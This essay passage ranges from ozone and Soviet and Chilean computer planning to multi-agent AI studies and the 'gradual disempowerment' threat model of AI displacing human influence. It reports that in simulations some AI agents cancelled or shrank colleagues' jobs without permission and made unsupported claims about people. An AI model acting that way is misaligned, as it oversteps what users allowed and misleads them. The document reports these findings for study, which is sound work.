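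Barrett proposed breaking the climate problem into smaller ones, with separate but linked agreements for individual gases. Governments have since done this for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the chemicals that replaced CFCs in many refrigerators. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed in Kigali to reduce them too. World HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). WMO expects the reduction to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

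Climate policy as a whole has had some influence on warming, but so far it falls well short of control. When governments signed the Paris Agreement, the UN Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. By 2025, its estimate under existing policies had fallen to 2.8°C, but the agreement's goal was to keep warming well below 2°C.

### How much was luck

A sceptic can reply that successes like these are rare, narrow and lucky, and luck did play a large part in the ozone story. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have chosen compounds of bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently, and Crutzen thought this could have caused an ozone hole over the whole world, in every season, in the 1970s, before chemists knew what to look for. It was also lucky that the costs were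 low and that the country with the most to gain was so powerful.

But people made some of the favourable conditions themselves. DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and started again when it seemed likely. The substitutes were ready partly because governments were about to require them. Negotiators also designed the trade ban and the fund to create favourable conditions. And people can control something even if they need favourable conditions to do so, as a driver controls a car even though no one could steer it on sheet ice. But because luck played a part, one success gives little assurance about the next problem, which may be more expensive to fix or come with less warning.

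The objection that these successes are narrow is stronger. The Montreal Protocol changed what was inside refrigerators, and people went on using them much as before. Preventing a disaster also does not settle what kind of future people will have. Even so, for ozone the Protocol passes all four parts of the test. Governments understood the danger well enough, chose a common aim, saw the chemicals decline, and revised their rules repeatedly. They acted for their populations, some of which had not elected them, but every state had to consent. Poorer states could refuse until they got better terms, which the Japanese villagers under the shoguns could not do.

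Calvin's claim that humanity has never controlled its future is therefore false, although it may have been true of worldwide problems when Asimov wrote it in 1950. A weaker claim is still defensible, that humanity has controlled a few particular dangers but not its overall direction. Carbon dioxide emissions support this claim but count against Calvin's explanation, which was that people didn't understand the forces at work. Governments have understood for decades how emissions warm the climate, and they have agreed on what they want, but emissions are still rising.

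## Computers set to run an economy: the Soviet Union and Chile

Economic forces, the first on Calvin's list, are also the ones people have most often proposed handing over to machines. Governments could repair the ozone layer by restricting one family of chemicals, but an economy consists of millions of products, and making one usually requires many others. Machine management, in which machines set production, distribution or policy for a whole society, would have to deal with all of them together. When a computer still filled a room, the Soviet Union and Chile each tried to build part of such a system.

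### A machine for governing

On 28 December 1948, the newspaper *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican and philosopher, about a "machine for governing". It appeared a few weeks after *Cybernetics*, a book by the American mathematician Norbert Wiener, according to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system uses the results of its last action to correct the next one.

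Dubarle compared government to a game with a vast number of players and incomplete rules. A machine with enough data could estimate how the population would behave and recommend a move, which would make the state the best-informed player at every level. In a sentence that *The Cybernetic Hypothesis* quotes, he imagined such a machine making up for the failings of ordinary politics, "for better or worse, who knows?"

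Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), replied that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. He feared that a person or a small group would use it to increase their power over everyone else, and that politicians would adopt methods as narrow as a machine's even without having one. His warning about the people who use such machines applies however capable the machines become, though his reassurance covered only those of his time.

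### Can a planner do without prices?

Economists had been arguing over whether anyone could plan an economy since 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises published *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*. To see his argument, suppose a planner can build a bridge with 100 tonnes of steel and 5,000 hours of work, or with 60 tonnes and 9,000 hours. An engineer can confirm that both bridges will stand, but can't tell which wastes less. That depends on what else the extra 40 tonnes of steel or 4,000 hours of work could produce. In a market, the builder can compare what the two bridges cost. If the state owns all the steel and factories, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices, and Mises concluded that the planner would be guessing.

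The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up.

Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), objected that no planner has all the necessary facts in one place. A shipper knows which vessel will sail half empty next week, and a foreman knows which machine is about to fail. Much of this knowledge is out of date before anyone can put it into a table. Hayek thought prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less of it without needing to know why.

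Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), which appeared after his death. He now thought a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second, and he described the market as an old-fashioned calculating device. He still saw a use for markets when there were too many equations for the available computers. His argument is a better answer to Mises than to Hayek, because a computer can calculate prices only after someone supplies the data.

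The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had worked out in 1939 how prices can come from a calculation. His method, now called linear programming, finds the best plan when resources are limited. Suppose a workshop has 100 metres of cloth and 90 hours of labour. A sheet takes 2 metres and 1 hour, and a coat takes 2 metres and 3 hours. The planner values a sheet at 3 points and a coat at 5. If s is the number of sheets and c the number of coats, the problem is:

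maximise 3s + 5c, where 2s + 2c ≤ 100 and s + 3c ≤ 90

The best plan is 30 sheets and 20 coats, worth 190 points. One more metre of cloth or one more hour of labour would add 1 point. These values, called shadow prices, measure what the planner would lose by using cloth or labour elsewhere, which Mises thought only a market could reveal. But they depend on the stocks the workshop reported and the points the planner chose.

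### OGAS: a network for the Soviet economy

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, first used computers in single factories. At one steelworks, blowing air through a batch of molten iron to burn off carbon took about 12 minutes, but testing the result took another 30 to 40. Operators often stopped too early and had to start again. In *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*, which he recorded in January 1982, Glushkov says that a computer's advice on when to stop raised output by at least 10 per cent. An operator still worked the controls, because no director would trust such expensive equipment to a machine he did not understand.

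In 1962 Alexei Kosygin, who became prime minister two years later, asked Glushkov to work on a computer system for the whole economy, which became known by its Russian initials, OGAS. Glushkov's first design linked about 100 large computing centres in industrial cities to some 20,000 smaller ones in factories and offices. It would let authorised users look up data from anywhere in the network. According to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*, state plans rather than market prices would still determine what was produced, but computer models would make the planning faster. Glushkov estimated the cost at 20 billion roubles over fifteen years and told Kosygin that the project would be harder than the space and nuclear programmes combined.

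Glushkov had reason to expect opposition, because Anatoly Kitov, a military computer specialist, had lost his job and his Party membership for proposing a joint military and civilian network in 1959. By Glushkov's account, the head of the Central Statistical Administration fought OGAS and persuaded Kosygin that the agency already gave the state all the information it needed. In 1964 the government told that same agency to rework the plan. The state planning agency, Gosplan, then took over, and by 1968 it had produced only a decree that let each ministry build its own system. Some economists offered Kosygin a rival reform that relied more on economic incentives, and said it would cost no more than the paper its decree was printed on.

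The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, considered OGAS on 1 October 1970, while Kosygin and the Party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, described a poultry farm where a computer switched on lights and music to make the hens lay more, and suggested automating all the poultry farms first. The Politburo approved a network of computing centres but dropped the economic models. Two years later, Glushkov learned that Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that the Party would use the new system's managing committee to check up on Kosygin's decisions.

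Glushkov obtained an order for 600 factory systems in nine ministries to follow one standard design, but only one ministry really did so. *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015) compares the ministries to separate fiefdoms with incompatible systems. The new computers multiplied paperwork. Soviet offices circulated about 4 billion documents a year in the early 1970s and about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. A factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

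Most of the inside account comes from Glushkov, who was dying when he gave it and also suspected the CIA of turning Soviet leaders against computers. But other evidence supports his view of the ministries. In a declassified paper, the CIA predicted that Soviet managers would resist linked systems, which left "little room for error or obfuscation". Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, also blames competition between self-interested Soviet institutions, and contrasts it with the cooperation and public money behind the American network ARPANET.

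Even if the ministries had been willing, they would not have had enough computers. According to *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers in January 1970, compared with 62,500 in the United States. Glushkov's design called for more than three times as many computing centres as the country had computers.

The Soviet Union officially had a single planner, but its ministries had the problem Adam Ferguson described, in which many people have plans but no way to combine them. A ministry that kept its figures to itself could hide spare capacity and mistakes. If all the ministries did so, none could rely on the others' data, and all suffered the resulting shortages. This was another collective action problem, and OGAS could have solved it only if the ministries had first agreed to share their figures.

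### Cybersyn: telex machines in Chile

Chile's project was smaller and left more decisions to the factories. Salvador Allende became president in 1970 and set out to make Chile socialist by peaceful means. The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn* describes how he wanted the state to take over major industries while preserving elections, free speech and the rule of law. His government did not fully control the pace of nationalisation. In April 1971 workers at the Yarur textile mill struck to demand that the state take it over, and other workers soon made similar demands.

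Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development corporation, had to find a way to manage all these firms. In 1971 he asked for help from Stafford Beer, a British consultant who applied cybernetics to management. Their project became known as Cybersyn. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) tells its history from archives and interviews.

The team drew a flow chart of production at each nationalised factory and picked out a few figures to follow, such as output, stocks of raw material and absences. Factories were to send these figures to Santiago every day by telex, a network of linked teleprinters. A mainframe computer compared each figure with its recent history to determine whether a change was an ordinary fluctuation or the start of a trend. If it looked like a trend, the factory's manager received the first warning. Higher officials would hear of it only if the manager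 failed to solve the problem within an agreed time.

Beer meant this delay to protect the factories' independence. It also reduced how much information anyone at the top had to read, whereas Soviet officials had more than they could handle. The computer checked for signs of trouble rather than calculating an optimal plan for Chile, and people decided how to respond.

Cybersyn's main test came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike with CIA support. Americas Quarterly reports that 50,000 trucks blockaded the streets of Santiago. The government used the telex network to find out which unions were still loyal and which roads were open, and to guide about 200 trucks into the city.

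*Networked Information and Industrial Output* tries to measure how much the network helped. The strike reduced Chile's industrial output by roughly 9 per cent. The study estimates how badly it should have hurt each of twenty industrial sectors, given their dependence on transport and supplies. The four sectors that the government had chosen as priorities outperformed these estimates by an average of 17 index points. To test whether this could be chance, the study reassigned the priority labels at random. About one random assignment in ten produced a gap between priority and other sectors at least as large as the real one, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The benefits were also concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military distribution, so soldiers delivering goods, rather than the telex machines, may explain part of the result.

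Most of Cybersyn never came into regular use. The team built a prototype operations room with futuristic armchairs and wall screens, but never moved it to the presidential palace as planned. An economic simulator for trying out policies remained experimental. Beer also wanted to give citizens dials to show the government how satisfied they were, and his son built a prototype from old radio parts. The military coup of 11 September 1973 overthrew the elected government and ended the project.

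Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project "a masterful branding effort" rather than a road to socialism. That is a fair description of the operations room and its armchairs, but too harsh on the telex network, which gave ministers real influence during the emergency of October 1972. The network succeeded because people could send each other messages quickly, so it shows the value of good communications but provides little evidence about whether a machine could manage an economy.

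### A calculation that takes a thousand years

Neither country got as far as calculating a full plan. In his essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the American statistician Cosma Shalizi asks how long that would take. The essay responds to *Red Plenty*, Francis Spufford's novel about the Soviet planners, in which an economist calculates that Glushkov's scheme would take the best available machine a hundred million years.

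For the best general methods that Shalizi considered, the number of steps needed to solve a linear programme grows in proportion to:

(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε)

Here n is the number of quantities to decide, m is the number of constraints and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows along with n, the time grows as n^3.5, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a larger error saves relatively little time, because ε appears only inside a logarithm. For example, raising the accepted error from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent only halves the time.

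The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, counting each type of ball bearing and each size of brown shoe. In 2012, good software on a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different variables. With a thousand places, the calculation would take about a thousand years, even if the 12-million-variable problem took only one second, as Shalizi generously assumes. If the plan also distinguishes dates, the number of variables may be another thousand times larger.

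Better algorithms change these figures greatly. In 2019 the computer scientists Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published a method whose running time grows roughly as n^2.4. The table applies both growth rates to Shalizi's starting point of one second. It ignores differences in the two methods' fixed overhead, so it shows only how fast the running time grows.

| Variables in the plan | Time if it grows as n^3.5 | Time if it grows as n^2.4 |
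|---|---|---|
| 12 million (products only) | 1 second | 1 second |
| 12 billion (products in 1,000 places) | about 1,000 years | about 6 months |
| 12 trillion (also at 1,000 dates) | about 30 trillion years | about 8 million years |

A machine a million times faster than the imagined desktop would also cut the thousand years to about eight hours and, with the better method, the eight million years to eight years. Shalizi joked that optimal planning might become feasible in the early twenty-second century, but his numbers depend too heavily on the method and the machine to support a lasting objection to planning.

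He also identifies a difficulty that faster computation does less to remove. Linear programming assumes that the ten-thousandth pair of shoes takes the same resources as the first, but many activities have large fixed costs. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and fuel even if it is nearly empty, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. No known method solves all problems of this kind efficiently. But markets also handle them badly, since high fixed costs tend to produce monopolies, and a plan could be useful without being optimal.

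### Honest data and the choice of an aim

A fast computer may still produce a bad plan if it is given false data. In the workshop example, suppose the manager reports 60 hours of labour instead of the true 90. The computer correctly calculates that the best plan for 60 hours is 45 sheets and 5 coats, worth 160 points instead of 190. The manager easily meets the target, and a third of the workers' time goes to waste. Soviet managers had good reason to underreport, because a factory that revealed its full capacity could expect a higher target the next year.

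Shalizi says there is no good mathematical remedy for such lies. He may be too pessimistic, because since the 1970s economists have designed rewards that make honesty the best choice in some situations, and meters and cameras can now replace many written reports. But rewards use up resources, and people learn to aim for whatever the meter measures. In Asimov's story the Machines reject figures that clash with the rest of their data, but they would not catch a manager who has always understated the workshop's capacity, because those figures would be consistent. Honest records also need work, and *Optimizing things in the USSR* quotes a researcher who complained of spending 90 per cent of the time cleaning data.

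The best plan in the example also depends on how many points the planner assigns to each good. If a coat is worth 10 points instead of 5, the best plan is 30 coats and no sheets, with 40 metres of cloth left over. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. Kantorovich avoided choosing such values by fixing the proportions of goods in advance, for example three sheets for every two coats, but somebody still has to choose the proportions.

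Shalizi doubts that voting could settle an economic plan, because no one has meaningful preferences about 12 million products in a thousand places. Citizens could vote on a short summary, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also favour some people over others. A dictator would have the same trouble, even if people accepted the dictator's right to choose.

Markets make this choice too, by giving most weight to the wishes of people with the most money. Shalizi considers the results repulsive when incomes are very unequal. He credits markets with providing feedback, since producers learn from unsold goods that something is wrong without anyone having to collect the information centrally. He also points out that large companies plan a great deal internally. They can do so partly because profit gives them a clear, narrow aim, which a whole society lacks.

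### AI agents sharing a budget

AI may weaken Hayek's argument more than earlier computers did. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI can record local knowledge that used to stay in people's heads and help a central office use it. They expect this to favour more centralised decisions. A language model could, for example, question every foreman in a country each morning. It would be much harder to find out which foremen were lying, or to reconcile citizens who wanted different things.

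Researchers have also begun to test how well AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for their users, share limited resources. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between service A, which could complete six more jobs, and service B, which could complete two. The agents did not know these capacities and couldn't see each other's choices. When they all learned that an earlier job at A had succeeded, all nine sometimes chose A, so three jobs failed while B went unused. If each had chosen A with a probability of 81 per cent, they would have completed 7.29 jobs on average instead of six. The shared information led them to make the same choice when some needed to use B. Hayek's buyers of tin also all receive the same price, but each responds according to what tin is worth to them.

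*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing a computing budget too small for all their jobs, programmers trying to get their changes into shared software before a deadline, a fully booked clinic with urgent patients, and groups of people ordering food or booking trips together.

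The table gives results for one model, Claude Opus 5, when the separate agents could communicate. The clinic figures are for patients whose information arrived over several calls.

| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Shared software | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
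| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

In the fourth setting, the single agent honoured a particular user's request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed in several ways. In the computing setting, many agents never acted. For one model, the share of agents that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some other models' agents cancelled or shrank their colleagues' jobs without permission. In the group bookings, agents often completed the order before reading a message that contained the request.

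Simple changes closed much of the gap. In the software setting, a team whose leader and members all knew the release manager's priorities achieved 97 per cent of the best possible value, more than the single agent. Clearer booking rules raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 71 to 95 per cent across the scenarios, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. Separate agents can outperform a central one if they share good rules. This arrangement is closer to Lange's early scheme, in which planners set prices and firms respond to them, than to a computer that directs everything.

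These results don't settle the argument between planning and markets. The teams had no prices and could not buy or sell their places in the queue, so they were not a market. The study also left out the two problems that faster computers had not solved, because Paliskara and colleagues decided in advance what counted as success and the simulated users had no reason to hide what they knew.

The simulations were also much smaller than a national economy. The largest had 52 agents, whereas the Soviet Union had nearly 50,000 industrial establishments. A single agent did well partly because it received every request directly, which would be much harder at a national scale. A machine planner for a whole economy would probably have to divide the work among many agents, which would depend on each other's reports, as the Soviet ministries did. Paliskara and colleagues found unsupported claims about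 people in more than half of the Claude teams' group bookings. Claude Opus 5, one of the two models in those teams, identified these claims, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones. Still, the finding suggests that replacing factory managers with AI would not by itself guarantee honest data.

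## What changes when the economy no longer needs people

Soviet factory managers could hide spare capacity from the planners, and Chilean truck owners could disrupt industry by refusing to drive. Both groups could hurt a government that depended on their work, even though neither controlled the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this kind of dependence has long protected ordinary people and that AI could end it. If so, people could lose that protection even if Calvin is right that humanity never controlled its future.

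Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures mostly serve human wants, though imperfectly, partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think a less visible reason matters more: none of these systems has ever been able to run without human work and thought. If AI does that work better and more cheaply, the systems can thrive whether or not people do. Human influence would then shrink step by step, without any AI having to seize power.

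### Workers, audiences and citizens

Farmers, hauliers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because someone needs their work. If AI replaces that work, those customers lose the wages that give firms a reason to serve them. This can happen even if no firm wants it, because a company that keeps human staff, or waits for a person to approve each decision, loses business to one that doesn't, much as Japanese lords without muskets lost land to lords who had them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and workers moved to other tasks. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to handle nearly all mental work, which would leave workers few tasks to move to.

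Early wage gains could be misleading. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last. People might then live comfortably on investments or state payments but make few decisions about what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to afford necessities.

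Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas and customs to organisms that live in human hosts. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, help their hosts, and others exploit them. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers eventually lost them, which limited the damage. Ideas that AI systems write, recommend and pass on to each other would have no such limit. As an early example, they describe Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people made Sydney famous, so the case is only weak evidence that a culture could survive without a human audience.

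Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs guards who will obey orders. AI could provide revenue, surveillance and weapons without any of these people. Writing about national security in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) similarly expect a country's power to depend less on its population and more on how many advanced AI chips it has.

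### Why one system might not rescue another

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If the government protected culture by deciding what AI may publish, it would gain power over what voters believe. Giving voters more power over the government would make policy depend more on whatever shapes their opinions. Companies that profit from automation could also spend those profits on lobbying and publicity, as tobacco firms did for decades.

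*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms as proof that the process has begun. That evidence is disputed, since experiments that changed what people saw in their feeds for three months during the 2020 American election found little effect on their political attitudes.

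### A budget that hardly depends on workers

Suppose a government has a budget of 100 units and spends 10 of them on schools, fair courts and elections. If it stopped this spending, people would work less productively and evade more tax, and revenue from taxes on work would fall by 30 per cent. The table compares a government that gets 80 units from taxes on work with one that gets only 10, because taxes on AI profits have replaced the rest.

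| | Labour pays for most of the budget | Labour pays for a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | 80 | 10 |
| Other revenue | 20 | 90 |
| Saved by ending schools, courts and elections | 10 | 10 |
| Labour revenue lost by ending them | 24 | 3 |
| Net effect on the budget | −14 | +7 |
| Labour revenue lost in a one-month general strike | 6.7 | 0.8 |

A ruler who cared only about money would keep the schools and elections in the first case and end them in the second. Ending them becomes profitable when taxes on work fall below about 33 units, since 30 per cent of 33 is roughly the 10 units saved. If the second government also paid its citizens an income of 40 units, it could threaten to withhold that 40, while they could withhold only 10 from it.

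Growth could change the result. If AI made the budget five times as large, the workers' tenth of it would be 50 units, and ending the schools and elections would cost the ruler 15 units and save only 10. The ruler's choice depends on the amount workers contribute, not their share. But schooling might add less to output once AI did most skilled work. If ending these services reduced labour revenue by only 10 per cent, the ruler would lose 5 units and again gain by ending them.

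### What happened in oil states

Some governments already fund themselves with money their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most examples depend on oil. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

Oil countries differ from others in many ways, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Haber and Menaldo (2008) therefore followed each country over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy. The version they published in 2011 used data going back to 1800.

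Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed those data and found that dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, those without oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the wave of nationalisations in the 1970s. Until then, a few foreign companies had taken most of the profits from poorer countries' oil, so rulers there still depended on their taxpayers. Andersen and Ross knew this history when they chose the dividing year, but the result held for every alternative they tried from 1982 to 1990.

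That timing supports Kulveit and colleagues, because oil began to hold back democracy when governments started receiving the money. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, also trace the effect to government revenue rather than to resource income itself. They blame poor revenue data for much of the earlier disagreement.

Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* tested the connection between tax and political voice more directly, using a property tax campaign that officials ran in neighbourhoods chosen at random from 356 in a large Congolese city. Only 11.6 per cent of owners in the taxed neighbourhoods paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Even so, residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, an increase of 31 per cent. Being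 asked to pay tax made people demand more of a say, though the government did not have to grant it.

The oil evidence mostly concerns dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, so it is a weaker guide to what would happen in established democracies. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* points out that Norway, Canada and Denmark produce a great deal of oil and remain stable democracies. It also cites the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without. A lack of political voice does not always bring poverty either, since citizens of the rich Gulf monarchies live comfortably. But even an oil-rich government needs human soldiers, police and officials. AI could replace them too, so the comparison with oil states may understate the danger.

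### Steering a force and being needed by it

After the Black Death, English workers influenced the economy without controlling it. Their pay rose for decades, despite Parliament's attempt to cap it, because employers were short of workers. The workers didn't need to plan or agree on anything to have this influence.

Being needed protects people only if they can withhold their work. Some European lords responded to a labour shortage by strengthening serfdom, and plantation owners enslaved people whose labour they needed. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while depending on human labour. They argue that a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses, but Atlantic slavery lasted for more than three centuries, so this limit can allow severe abuse for a very long time.

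People who never steered the economy could still have had influence over it because it needed their work, and they could lose that influence under the Machines. This weakens Calvin's conclusion that humanity loses nothing. People could also have influenced war, which needed soldiers and taxpayers, but not the climate, which never depended on them. In Asimov's story, people still work in the steel mills and on the canals, but refusing to cooperate achieves nothing because the Machines allow for each refusal in advance. Past employers and kings had selfish reasons to keep people alive and fairly cooperative, but people under the Machines would have to rely on the Machines' good intentions alone.

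### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, they rely on technological determinism and include only the feedback that makes matters worse, leaving out political movements, conflict, and the ways people interpret what is happening to them. Interpretation alone can have large effects. For example, customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives. Countries might then take different paths, and some trends could reverse.

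He is right that the mechanism is incomplete. Kulveit and colleagues list many incentives to replace people but do not estimate how strong these are compared with the forces against them, so they have not shown that the decline would continue to the end. They do discuss resistance, arguing that each remedy tends to strain another part of society and that countries which hold back may fall behind those that don't.

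*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to explain why opposition might fail. In its scenario, set around 2049, governments keep rushing to help industries in visible collapse while people's role in the economy slowly shrinks. This is plausible, but governments don't always behave that way. They agreed to limit CFCs decades before most of the predicted damage would have happened.

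Successful resistance in the past often depended on leverage that AI would weaken. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, says that industrial countries built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. Those governments faced workers who could stop the factories and soldiers who might side with them. Effective resistance to AI would probably have to come early, while strikes can still do serious economic damage. Jedlička's objection is therefore more convincing for that period than for later.

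### Ownership, votes and law

People who do no paid work still have some power today. Pensioners live on savings and state payments, and politicians in democracies seek their support because they vote. If everyone owned shares in AI companies and kept the right to vote, perhaps everyone could live as pensioners do.

Pensioners may be safer than a whole population without work, because the workers who pay for pensions expect to need them one day. Carvalho argues that once the rich and powerful no longer depend on other people's labour, they will have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. Legal rights also have to be enforced. An election removes a government only if officials and soldiers obey the winner, so a government that has replaced them with AI it controls could ignore the result.

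Ownership may not remain a strong source of power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats were very powerful when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They lost it slowly, though. The House of Lords could block most legislation until 1911, about 140 years after the first water-powered cotton mills. Legal power and property can evidently preserve a group's influence for generations after the economy stops depending on that group. But the aristocrats had a great deal of both, while most people today own little beyond a home and a pension. Any plan to replace wages with ownership would have to spread the ownership while workers still had the power to insist on it.

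### AI that represents people

Another hope is that aligned AI, whose aims and conduct match what people intend or value, would solve the problem. Each person could have an AI delegate that followed politics, negotiated and objected on their behalf. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose such delegates. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) goes further and gives the AI the goal of increasing people's power, defined as their ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and distributing it fairly. The paper leaves out people's ability to affect each other's power, which is a large part of politics.

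Kulveit and colleagues reply that every AI system could do what its user asked while society drifted away from what people want. An honest delegate for a company would still replace its workers if that was the delegate's task. A delegate for one of those workers might argue well but would have little to bargain with. Separate agents can also get in each other's way, as Paliskara and colleagues found when they gave each user a separate agent instead of one shared agent.

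Delegates could, however, help with the problem Ferguson identified, that many people's plans conflict. If delegates could find an agreement acceptable to millions of people and check that everyone kept it, they might give humanity more control than it has ever had. They would have to be available before the people they represented lost the means to enforce an agreement.

### Measuring the loss

Labour's share of income is the most familiar indicator. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that in the United States it had stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. But a narrower official series, covering businesses outside farming, fell from 66.2 per cent in late 1960 to 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). By the second quarter it was 52.8 per cent, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Crosby, 2026,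 *A new low for American workers*).

AI probably explains little of the fall in labour's share of US income so far. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a speech in which Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve official, dated the start of the decline to 2001. *Workers' share of America's income is a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who says the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Part of the latest fall may come from how statisticians count tariffs. If a firm earns 100, pays 54 in wages and pays 2 in tariffs, labour's share is 54 per cent of the total but about 55 per cent of the 98 left after tariffs. Haver Analytics, a data company, makes this kind of correction and concludes that the widely expected AI-driven fall "hasn't happened yet".

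Labour's share is also an imperfect measure of how much an economy needs people. English workers in 1300 were poorly paid because there were so many of them, but nobody could have brought in the harvest without them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking other measures too, such as AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how hard new laws are for a person to understand.

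*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about individuals. The study, which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of the worrying conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged. A few later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

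Among conversations that users sent feedback on, the share with moderate or severe potential for such harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of users sending feedback may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) links people's use of AI to how much agency they feel they gain from it, and these ratings suggest that the feeling can be wrong. None of this measures a population's control over its economy or government, since a person could write every message without help and still be unable to affect either.

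*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index for someone who takes advice from an AI. In simplified form it is:

disempowerment = value the person could have achieved alone − value the person can expect with the AI

Both values are measured by the goals the person had at the start, so an AI cannot improve its score by persuading people to want less. If someone could have achieved 60 alone and can expect 45 with the AI, the index is 15. If good advice raises the expected value from 45 to 80, the index falls to −20, even if the person can no longer manage without the adviser. Calvin's Machines would do very well on this index, which measures whether people get what they wanted but not whether they could get it if the adviser changed.

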